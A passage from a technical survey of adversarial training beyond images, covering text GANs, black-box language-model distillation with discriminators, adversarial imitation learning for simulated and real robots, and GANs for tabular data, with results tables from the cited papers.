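Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the new word, $Y_{1:t-1}$ stands for the words before it, and each $Y^{(n)}$ is a full sentence of length *T* that begins with those words followed by *y<sub>t</sub>*. If three sentences that begin "the cat sat" score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the word "sat" gets their average, 0.4, as its reward. The last word needs no rollout, so with ten rollouts for each of the other words, a 20-word sentence takes 190 extra completions.

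Training runs as follows:

1. Train the generator on real text by maximum likelihood.
2. Train the discriminator to separate real text from the generator's.
3. Generate sentences, estimate each word's reward with rollouts, and make words with high rewards more likely.
4. Retrain the discriminator on new generated text, then return to step 3.

Yu and colleagues generated the "real" data with a randomly initialised network, the *oracle*. Because the oracle can compute the probability of any sequence, they could measure the results exactly, scoring generated sequences by their average negative log-probability (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.736, a model trained by maximum likelihood 9.038 and random tokens 10.310. Seventy experts also judged Chinese poems, and took 54% of SeqGAN's for human work, compared with 42% of the maximum-likelihood model's and 60% of the real ones.

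These results led to more text GANs, including RankGAN and LeakGAN, nearly all of which began with maximum-likelihood training. If the generator starts from random weights, the discriminator easily rejects every sentence, so no choice of words gets a useful reward. Even after pre-training, the rewards are noisy, because each word's reward depends on which completions the generator happened to sample.

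### Why quality scores misled the field

The oracle score measures how probable the generated text is, but not how varied it is. In the earlier three-outcome example, the data contain A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator that matches the data exactly has an average negative log-probability of 1.03, while one that only ever produces A gets a better (lower) score of 0.69. BLEU, the usual measure on real text, has the same weakness. It counts how many of a sample's short word sequences also occur in reference texts, so a model can get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence.

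In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed how much this mattered by adjusting the *temperature* α of ordinary language models, which requires no retraining. The model raises each word probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 0.4, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.725, 0.202 and 0.073, so the model chooses likely words more often. A model trained on news wrote broken sentences at a temperature of 2, grammatical but often incoherent ones at 1, and good, varied ones at 0.7. At 0, it always produced the same sentence about a company's share price.

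On the oracle test, the GAN scores are those in the papers that introduced each method:

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last row has the best score, but the output is useless because the model repeats a single sequence at that temperature. The apparent progress GANs made on this score over several years could therefore have come from a loss of variety alone. Caccia and colleagues also found that a generator's variety dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

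Their remedy was the *temperature sweep*, in which they generate text from each model at many temperatures, measure quality and variety at each one, and compare the resulting curves. One model is clearly better if its curve shows higher quality at every level of variety. A single point per model often isn't enough to tell which is better, as the results on news sentences show. Self-BLEU compares a model's samples with one another, so a high value means repetitive text.

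| Text | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Real training sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Maximum likelihood beat LeakGAN on both measures, but SeqGAN's text was more varied and much worse, so only a sweep can compare those two.

To give GANs a fair chance, Caccia and colleagues built their own version of SeqGAN, adding improvements from later papers that they could switch on or off individually. They ran 300 tuning trials for this GAN and a sixth as many for maximum likelihood. Their GAN beat the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN code, but maximum likelihood was better at every level of variety, on both the oracle data and news. The best GANs had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pre-training, so they had moved least from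 the maximum-likelihood solution.

Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias does less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training. The temperature sweep is imperfect, since lowering the temperature of each word is different from lowering it for the whole sentence, and it favours predictable openings. The study also covers only free generation, in which a model writes sentences without a prompt and variety matters most.

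### ScratchGAN

The strongest reply came from de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*. They suspected that pre-training kept earlier GANs too close to maximum likelihood to improve on it, so they removed it. Their model, ScratchGAN, has a discriminator that reads a sentence word by word and judges each beginning. Every word then gets its own reward, without rollouts:

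$$r_t = 2 D(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1}) - 1$$

Each word receives a reward between −1 and 1, and the generator learns to maximise the sum of that reward and the rewards of later words, with less weight on distant ones. Larger batches, which average out noise in the policy gradient, helped most. Restricting the discriminator so that it could not memorise the training text also helped a great deal. The method was stable, with no collapse in 50 runs from different random starts.

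De Masson d'Autume and colleagues compared generated text with real text using a version of FID that replaces image features with numerical summaries of sentences. Lower scores are better, and ScratchGAN scored 0.015 on news, compared with 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like model without pre-training. It also scored slightly better than maximum likelihood and copied fewer long passages from the training data. But its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, was 154 on unseen news, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood has an advantage on perplexity because it trains on it directly, but a second measure also suggested that it gave more varied text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues call the two methods comparable, while a later revision of *Language GANs Falling Short* cites their results as further evidence that maximum likelihood performs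 better.

An identity in their paper explains why the gain was so small. Suppose that the reward for a sentence is the exact density ratio, which a perfect discriminator provides:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\, \nabla \log p_g(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla \log p_g(x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the maximum-likelihood gradient, since weighting generated samples by the density ratio gives them the distribution of the data. With a perfect discriminator, a text GAN would therefore only follow the same gradient as maximum-likelihood training, which estimates it directly from the data with less noise. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hoped that an imperfect, learned discriminator would do better by generalising to sentences missing from the training set. An image GAN can't be trained directly by maximum likelihood in this way,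 because its generator doesn't compute the probability of an image.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, November 2025) returned to the idea with a different goal, which was to train a small *student* model to answer like a larger *teacher* that belongs to another company and returns only text, without probabilities. The ordinary method trains the student by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers, so the student never gets feedback on its own answers. This is the exposure-bias problem again.

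Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), treats the student as the generator. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output for a score, and it compares answers to the same prompt *x*:

$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(x, y_{\text{student}})\big)\Big]$$

This is the paired loss used in image GANs such as R3GAN. It gave better results than scoring each answer separately (48.9 against 47.9 for the smallest student, on the scale described below). The student learns through a policy gradient method called GRPO. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO computes each answer's reward by subtracting the average of the eight discriminator scores from that answer's score, then dividing by the spread of the scores. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely.

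Before this game starts, both networks warm up for one pass through the data. The student trains on the teacher's answers in the ordinary way, while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. With a student of 7 billion parameters, the full method scored 50.8. Without the student's warm-up it scored 49.7, because the discriminator could tell the answers apart too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary distillation (49.2).

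The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4o graded the student's answer and a reference answer that it wrote, each from 1 to 10. The score is the student's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means that the student did as well as the reference. The table covers prompts from the same source as the training data, and the teacher scored 51.7 on them.

| Student | Before | Ordinary distillation | GAD |
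|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The scale compresses differences. If the reference gets 8 marks, a score of 50.6 means about 8.2 marks and 52.1 about 8.7. On three sets of prompts from other sources, ordinary distillation barely helped the Qwen students and sometimes made them worse, while GAD improved every student. In nearly all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and rejected them less than 30% of the time.

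The largest student's score does not show that it surpassed its teacher. Ye and colleagues kept the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score, which biases the result upward. GAD's answers were also longer, averaging 439 tokens to the teacher's 329, and the grading instructions reward detail.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained one on answers from a student that had finished its warm-up, then froze the discriminator and used its scores as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With a discriminator that kept training, the student remained stable for thousands of steps. A fixed discriminator is accurate only for the kinds of answer in its training data, and optimisation drives the student away from those. A discriminator that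 keeps training soon learns from the student's new kinds of answer too.

### What changed after ScratchGAN

One difference is that both of GAD's networks start as capable language models, so the discriminator can judge the style and content of an answer from the beginning. The early text GANs used small recurrent networks. ScratchGAN could start from pre-trained word vectors, but its discriminator learned everything else about language from 300,000 news sentences or 4 million encyclopedia sentences. Pre-training was just as important for one-step image models, where adversarial distillation failed when it started from random parameters.

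The student also starts closer to its target. A model that writes freely has to match the whole variety of news or encyclopedia text, while the teacher's answers to one prompt vary far less, and the warm-up brings the student near them. GAD does worse where a gap remains. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that it gave smaller gains than the other methods compared in which students learn from their own answers. The paper suggests that on mathematics, where the student starts far from the teacher, the discriminator tells their answers apart so easily that it barely distinguishes one student answer from another. Some of the other methods need the teacher to grade the student's answers throughout training, whereas GAD needs the teacher's answers only once and so costs less to run.

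The aim has also changed. Losing variety is a failure in free generation, but a chatbot's user wants one good answer, and a small student model can't reproduce everything its teacher might write. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher that spreads its probability over ten outcomes in several clusters and a student that can only form a single bell curve. Ordinary distillation spreads the student across all the outcomes, including unlikely ones between clusters, while GAD concentrates it on a cluster it can match. This *mode-seeking* behaviour is also what made image GANs lose variety.

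However, GPT-4o graded only quality, and measuring quality alone misled researchers before 2018. Part of GAD's lead could come from giving less varied answers, and ordinary distillation might do the same at a lower temperature. Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for every model, so they did not test this possibility.

### Keeping old answers

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, September 2026), a paper led by Meta AI, addresses a weakness that GAD shares with other GANs. The discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers, which change after every update. If the student stops producing a certain kind of bad answer for a while, the discriminator stops learning to reject it, and the student can start producing it again. The paper's method stores 4,096 recent comparisons, about 16 steps' worth, and fills half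 of each discriminator batch from this store. The student still learns only from its newest answers.

Ma and colleagues prove that, for each prompt, the best possible discriminator score is

$$D^*(x, y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *q* is the distribution of the student answers that the discriminator trains on, and *c* is the same for every answer to a prompt. Suppose that the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. The gap between the scores of A and B is then log 16, or 2.77. If the stored answers are half A and half B, the mixture is 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. The reward still favours A, but it reacts less to the student's latest state.

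The stored answers also bias the reward. If the student already matches the teacher's 80/20 split but the store is still split 50/50, the formula gives a gap of 0.77 instead of zero, which pushes the student past its target until the store catches up. Ma and colleagues prove that the method estimates the reward more accurately only if this bias is small compared with the reduction in noise.

They compared it with GAD using three other models as judges. Each score is the average over four sets of prompts, and 50 again means on par with the reference answer.

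| Student | Judge | Before | Ordinary distillation | GAD | With stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
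| Llama, 8 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The stored answers helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these combinations share prompts, so they are not independent tests. In one run with them, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once, compared with six times for GAD. In 2019, ScratchGAN's designers tried training against past generators and found no gain.

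In the table's tests, each student always picked its most probable next token (a temperature of 0), so a difference in randomness can't explain GAD's lead over ordinary distillation. GAD still leads for both students, but its lead for the Qwen model ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the judge.

Another September 2026 paper, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), traces GAD's bottleneck to the step that turns discriminator scores into rewards within each group of answers. If the discriminator gives all eight answers nearly the same score, dividing by their small spread magnifies differences that may mean nothing. The warm-up may be less essential than it first appeared, since *TAD* (2026), which applies a similar approach to robots that learn by imitation, has no separate warm-up for the discriminator.

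### Making training data

Researchers have also used text GANs to produce training examples for other models. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with software that finds claims, premises and the links between them in a text. Labelled examples for this task are scarce, and one standard collection has only 289 training essays.

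The generator and discriminator are both language models with 8 billion parameters. The generator receives a real labelled example and writes three new ones. The discriminator then gets all four in random order and tries to pick out the real one. The generator's reward is higher when the discriminator gives the correct choice a lower probability, and a penalty discourages copying the original. The two networks take turns training for three rounds.

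On the essays, a model trained only on real examples had an average F1 score of 71.6 out of 100 (F1 combines missed and false detections). Adding examples from the same generator without adversarial training lowered the score to 70.5. Adding the best mixture of GPT-4o examples instead raised it to 73.4, and adding examples from the adversarially trained generator raised it to 75.9. The copying penalty may account for part of the gain over the plain generator.

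The older kind of text GAN is still used where large language models are unsuitable. For example, hate-speech detectors need toxic examples to train on, which commercial models are trained to avoid writing. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) therefore uses small recurrent generators, pre-trained by maximum likelihood as in SeqGAN. A large language model supplies only neutral text for the generators to move away from. Across four hate-speech datasets, detectors trained with the generated examples had higher average scores than those trained with the other augmentation methods compared, including examples written by GPT-4o.

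## Can it teach movement and control?

Adversarial training has taught simulated characters and robots to walk, jump and recover from falls. A robot's actions pass through a physics simulator before the discriminator receives the result, and the simulator blocks the gradient. The generator therefore learns from rewards, as in text GANs, where sampling words blocks the gradient, but the method became established in control more than in text.

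### Matching where the expert goes

In control, the generator is a *policy*, a network that takes the current state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and outputs an action, such as a force at each joint. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by maximum likelihood on an expert's recorded states and actions. It is prone to a form of exposure bias, since a small mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited.

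Suppose a vehicle has a 2% chance of leaving the path at each step and never returns once it has left. Its error rate on states from the expert's recordings is only 2%, but the chance that it is still on the path after 50 steps is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare everything the policy does with everything the expert does. Their method, GAIL, relies on the *occupancy measure*, which adds up how often a policy π is in state *s* and takes action *a*:

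$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of choosing *a* in state *s*, *P* is the probability of being in that state at step *t*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.98, an expert who never leaves the path has a total occupancy of 50 on it. The straying vehicle has only 25.3 on the path, so about half of its occupancy is in places the expert never goes.

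Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, since dividing ρ(*s*, *a*) by its sum over all actions gives back π(*a* | *s*). A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore behaves like the expert. GAIL treats the expert's state–action pairs as the real data, and the 2014 argument carries over with occupancy measures in place of distributions of samples. The policy minimises

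$$\text{JSD}(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\text{expert}}) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where *H* measures the randomness of the policy's choices. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in the simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*)), where *D* is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert.
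4. Update the policy with a policy gradient that credits each action with the rewards that follow it.

The last step also limits how far the policy can change at once, because the gradient is noisy.

### Few demonstrations, many trials

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. The experts were policies they had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true score. Each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs, so four gave only about 200.

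| Task | Numbers in the state | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper | 11 | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 111 | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
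| Humanoid | 376 | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (an arm) | 11 | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

GAIL did far better than cloning on most tasks but worse on Reacher. With four demonstrations on Reacher, rewarding randomness raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still below cloning's.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many trials. The hopper, half-cheetah and ant policies each took 25 million simulated steps to train, and the humanoid took 75 million. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what reinforcement learning needed to train the experts from the true score, while cloning needs no trials.

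The demonstrations also came from artificial experts. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, so a method that does well on artificial data may do badly on human data.

### Adversarial motion priors

Motion capture records an actor's poses but not the forces that produced them, so it provides no actions to clone. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) therefore replaced state–action pairs with transitions from one state to the next. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, applied this idea to animated characters. Their *adversarial motion prior* is a discriminator that rewards natural movement, while a separate reward sets the task:

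$$r = 0.5\, r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{style}}, \qquad r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s, s') - 1)^2\big]$$

The discriminator learns to output 1 for transitions from motion clips and −1 for transitions the character produces. A transition that scores 1 gets the full style reward, one that scores 0 gets 0.75, and one that scores −1 gets nothing. The task reward can be for something as simple as moving in a given direction at a given speed.

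Peng and colleagues stabilised training with a gradient penalty on the real data, similar to R1, and this penalty proved the most important component. They also kept old movements to train the discriminator on, as Ma and colleagues later did with language models' answers.

The largest dataset had 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, 434 seconds in total. A character trained on it walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, without being told which clip to use at which speed. It earned 0.90 of the maximum task reward, compared with 0.46 for a character trained only on walking clips. Another character, trained on clips that each showed either walking or punching, learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

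The main alternative is *motion tracking*, which rewards a character for staying close to a particular clip, frame by frame. Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 individual movements. Tracking had the smaller average joint error on 18 of them. For walking, the error was 1.8 centimetres with tracking and 3.0 with adversarial training. On the front flip, the adversarially trained character learned to shuffle forwards to avoid falling. But tracking needs someone, or another program, to choose the right clip for each moment, which is hard with a large collection of clips.

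Each policy needed 100 to 300 million steps, which is 39 to 116 days of simulated movement at 30 steps per second. The computation took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

### Humanoid robots and misleading cues

Adversarial motion priors are now common in robotics. *DAMP* (2026) uses one for humanoid walking, and *RoboStriker* (2026) uses one to keep humanoid boxing human-like. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) uses adversarial rewards for locomotion but tracking for handling objects.

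*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) points out that someone still has to choose which features of the movement the discriminator receives. With too few, it misses important differences, and with too many, it overfits. When Peng and colleagues left out the joint velocities, a character that should have rolled held a fixed pose on the ground instead.

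Using different features can also improve on the original method. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced poses with physical quantities such as momentum and contact forces. Their simulated humanoid withstood, at an 80% success rate, pushes 16.7% stronger than one trained with AMP could, and it recovered in about half the time.

Before a robot can imitate a person, a program has to map the person's movements onto the robot's body, and the result can have feet that slide or sink into the floor. A simulated robot can't reproduce these errors, so the discriminator can use them, rather than style, to tell the mapped movements from the robot's own, however well the robot moves. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify this as a cause of *saturation*, in which the discriminator becomes so confident that its rewards no longer guide the policy.

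Their remedy is to train two policies at once. One tracks the human clips in the simulator, so its movements obey the simulated physics, and the discriminator uses those movements as its real examples. The other learns the task. After about 2 billion samples, the new method had a lower tracking error than AMP on only 7 of 12 clips, but the gap between the discriminator's scores for real and generated movement was smaller on all 12.

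The difference was clearer on harder tasks. When the task reward specified only the goal, AMP failed to climb a box in simulation, and its attempt at getting up left the robot propped on its head. The new method learned both tasks, and a real humanoid climbed a platform 40% higher than the one in its reference clip. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card, with 8,192 simulations running in parallel.

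Random variation in the real examples also mattered. When the tracking policy acted without randomness, the discriminator relied on a few features and soon learned to tell real examples from generated ones. A moderate amount of noise gave the lowest error in the task policy, while too much made the tracking policy fail every time.

### Priors without a discriminator

A discriminator trained alongside one policy is of little use to another. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, measured how far a simulated humanoid's movements were from human data, using the Fréchet distance that underlies FID. When the humanoid walked to a goal, the distance was 1.91 with AMP, 233 with no style reward, and 316 with a frozen discriminator reused from another task. A frozen discriminator caused the same problem in language-model distillation.

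FMP, the paper's own method, replaces the discriminator with a flow-matching model trained in advance on human movement. It adds noise to the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement, uses the model to remove the noise, and rewards the robot for being close to the cleaned-up version. With the same frozen model, FMP scored distances of 5.42 and 4.04 on two tasks, where lower is better. AMP did better on both (1.91 and 2.24) when it trained a new discriminator for each.

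In a tennis test, the task reward was available only within about 0.1 seconds of hitting the ball. The policy always received the planned place and time of contact. Cheng and colleagues tested whether giving the same information to the discriminator or flow-matching model helped.

| Source of the style reward | Received the contact plan | Balls struck | Distance from human data |
|---|---|---|---|
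| None | – | 8% | 311 |
| AMP | No | 3% | 9.0 |
| AMP | Yes | 59% | 5.6 |
| FMP | No | 7% | 32.3 |
| FMP | Yes | 81% | 14.5 |

Without the plan, AMP rewarded natural-looking movements whether or not they suited the incoming ball. With the plan, AMP struck most balls and stayed closest to the human data, but FMP struck more balls.

### Why control succeeded where text did not

No study compares the two fields directly, but these results help to test the likely explanations.

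The strongest explanation is that the alternative to adversarial training was weaker for movement than for text. Maximum likelihood has enormous amounts of text to learn from, while demonstrations of movement are scarce. Cloning does improve with more data, as the half-cheetah's rise from −494 to 3,719 shows, but motion capture provides no actions to clone. The identity that made a perfect discriminator redundant for text doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the generator's probability for a whole sample. The probability of a sequence of poses depends on the simulator as well as the policy, and the simulator is an implicit model, which produces samples without giving their probabilities.

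The small size of the states explains less. GAIL matched the expert on the hopper, whose state has 11 numbers, and on the humanoid, whose state has 376, but did worse than cloning on Reacher, whose state also has 11. Still, all of these states are tiny compared with a photograph, and the humanoid's 17 continuous controls are easier to adjust gradually than a choice among thousands of words.

The method depends on endless trials, but they can't fully explain the difference, because a language model can also generate as much text as its designers can afford. A simulator also provides information that doesn't come from the discriminator. Peng and colleagues, for example, ended most trials as soon as any part of the body except the feet touched the ground, so a character that fell collected no further reward.

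Imitation doesn't require a separate task reward, since GAIL and the single-clip tests worked without one, but the reward matters more on robots. AMP learned to walk on flat ground and stairs when Zhang and colleagues added rewards for details such as foot clearance, and failed on other tasks without such help. The task reward probably also makes mode collapse less harmful, because a robot that has to reach a goal needs only one good way of walking. Peng and colleagues warn, however, that a policy trained on many clips tends to imitate only a few and may ignore movements that would suit its task better.

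## How has it done on tables, particle physics and weather?

People can't judge a generated medical record, particle shower or rain map at a glance, as they can a face, so researchers also measure the samples, for example by training a classifier on them or comparing their energies or rainfall with real data. GANs have had mixed results. On tables, a simple interpolation formula from 2002 often does as well or better. In particle physics, GANs made a slow simulation hundreds of times faster and entered routine use at CERN, though newer models are more accurate. In short-range rain forecasting, professional forecasters preferred a GAN in 2021, but much later work has moved to other methods.

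### Why tables are hard

A table mixes continuous columns, such as income, with discrete ones, such as occupation. In *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) counted the columns that are difficult to model in eight real datasets. Of 123 continuous columns, 57 had several peaks. Working hours, for example, might have one peak for part-time jobs and another for full-time jobs. In 636 of 1,048 categorical columns, one category filled more than 90% of the rows. A generator can easily leave out rare categories, a kind of mode collapse, because the omission changes the distribution so little that the discriminator hardly detects it.

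Discrete columns also cause the same problem for GANs as text does. The generator outputs probabilities, which are usually fractions, while real categories are encoded as 0s and 1s, so the discriminator can tell them apart. Table columns also have no natural order, so a convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring values being related, has no such relationships to use.

### How CTGAN prepares the data

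Xu and colleagues' model, CTGAN, uses plain, fully connected networks and the WGAN-GP loss. It produces its categories with Gumbel-softmax at a low temperature of 0.2. Its main innovations are in how it encodes and samples the data. Each continuous column goes through *mode-specific normalisation*:

1. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the column, one for each peak.
2. For each value, compute the probability that it came from each curve, and draw one curve at random with these probabilities.
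3. Replace the value by a marker for the chosen curve and by its distance from that curve's centre, divided by four standard deviations.

Suppose 30% of people work around 20 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 5, and 70% work around 40 hours, with a standard deviation of 3. A value of 34 hours has a 96% probability of belonging to the second peak. If the random draw picks that peak, the value becomes the marker (0, 1) and the number (34 − 40)/12 = −0.5, where 12 is four standard deviations. The generator can then choose a peak and a position within it separately, and the program converts both back into hours.

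To handle rare categories, CTGAN gives the generator a condition, such as "occupation = farmer", and adds a penalty if the generated row doesn't meet it. During training, CTGAN picks a discrete column at random, then picks a category from it with probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's row count, and shows the discriminator real rows from that category. If one category has 10 rows and another has 9,990, ordinary sampling picks the rare one 0.1% of the time. CTGAN picks it 20% of the time, because the logarithms of the two counts are 2.3 and 9.2.

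This would distort the data if the generator kept using the same frequencies after training. CTGAN instead draws conditions at their real frequencies when it generates the final table:

$$P(\text{row}) = \sum_k P_G(\text{row} \mid D = k)\, P(D = k)$$

Here *D* is a discrete column and *k* one of its categories.

Removing the components one at a time showed that the data preparation mattered most. The average score on real classification tasks fell by 36.5% without the condition and its sampling, and by 25.7% when a simple rescaling to the range from −1 to 1 replaced the mode-specific normalisation. Replacing WGAN-GP with the original GAN loss lowered it by only 6.5%.

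### Training on synthetic rows, testing on real ones

Most comparisons of tabular generators use the same test. Researchers train a prediction model on synthetic rows, then measure how well it predicts real rows held out of the generator's training. If the synthetic table preserves the relationships between the columns, the model should do nearly as well as one trained on real rows.

Xu and colleagues compared CTGAN with earlier GANs and with Bayesian networks, which model a table using direct dependencies between its columns. They also built TVAE, a variational autoencoder that prepares data the same way as CTGAN. The scores are average F1, where 1 is perfect.

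| Source of the training rows | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Real data | 0.743 |
| TVAE | 0.519 |
| CTGAN | 0.469 |
| CLBN (Bayesian network) | 0.382 |
| PrivBN (private Bayesian network) | 0.225 |
| TableGAN | 0.162 |
| VEEGAN | 0.143 |
| MedGAN | 0.137 |

CTGAN beat CLBN on seven of the eight datasets, while no earlier GAN beat it on more than three. But TVAE, which has no discriminator, did better than CTGAN on average, so the gain over the older GANs came at least partly from the encoding.

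### Diffusion and a formula from 2002

The comparison left out SMOTE, a method from 2002 for adding examples of rare classes. SMOTE picks a real row, finds its nearest neighbours and places a new row somewhere between it and one of them. For example, it could create a 62-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 145, halfway between a 60-year-old with 140 and a 64-year-old with 150.

*TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) included it in tests of a diffusion model for tables. The model adds bell-curve noise to the numerical columns and randomly swaps the categories in the discrete ones, and a network learns to undo both. The network learns the probabilities of the original categories directly, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through a sampled category as it does in a GAN.

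"TabDDPM: Modelling Tabular Data with Diffusion Models" tuned each method and trained CatBoost, a strong prediction model for tables, on the synthetic rows. CatBoost scored higher with TabDDPM's rows than with those from CTAB-GAN+, the best available tabular GAN, on all 16 datasets with reported results. Compared with SMOTE's rows, TabDDPM's gave better scores on eight datasets, worse on seven and the same on one. On California house prices, CatBoost explained 0.525 of the variation when trained on the GAN's rows, 0.836 with TabDDPM's, 0.840 with SMOTE's and 0.857 with real ones.

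Testing with weak prediction models can be misleading. When scores were averaged over five weaker models, TabDDPM's house-price rows appeared more useful than real data (0.695 against 0.663), so Kotelnikov and colleagues recommend testing with a strong, tuned model.

Tuning the generators matters too. Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models*, ran up to 300 tuning trials per model on each of three splits of 16 datasets. The table gives medians after tuning. *Detectability* is how well a newly trained classifier separates synthetic from real rows, where 0.5 is chance. *Closeness* is the share of synthetic rows that lie nearer to the training data than to unseen real data. It should be near 0.5, and a copy of the training data scores 1.

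| Generator | Detectability | Usefulness for prediction | Closeness | Tuning and training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1 h 37 min |
| TVAE | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 24 min |
| TabDDPM | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 18 min |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1 h 59 min |
| SMOTE | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.97 | under 1 min |
| Copy of the training data | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | – |

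With its default settings, CTGAN scored only 0.47 for usefulness and 0.99 for detectability. The diffusion models made the most realistic rows, but their advantage was no longer significant when every model had the same computing budget.

The detectability test is a kind of discriminator. Kindji and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and such tree models remain the best predictors for most tables. XGBoost easily recognised CTGAN's rows even though CTGAN had been trained against a neural discriminator, which suggests that the neural discriminator misses differences that trees find quickly. Tables also lack the kind of obvious structure that designers could build into discriminators for images and sound.

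### Small tables and newer benchmarks

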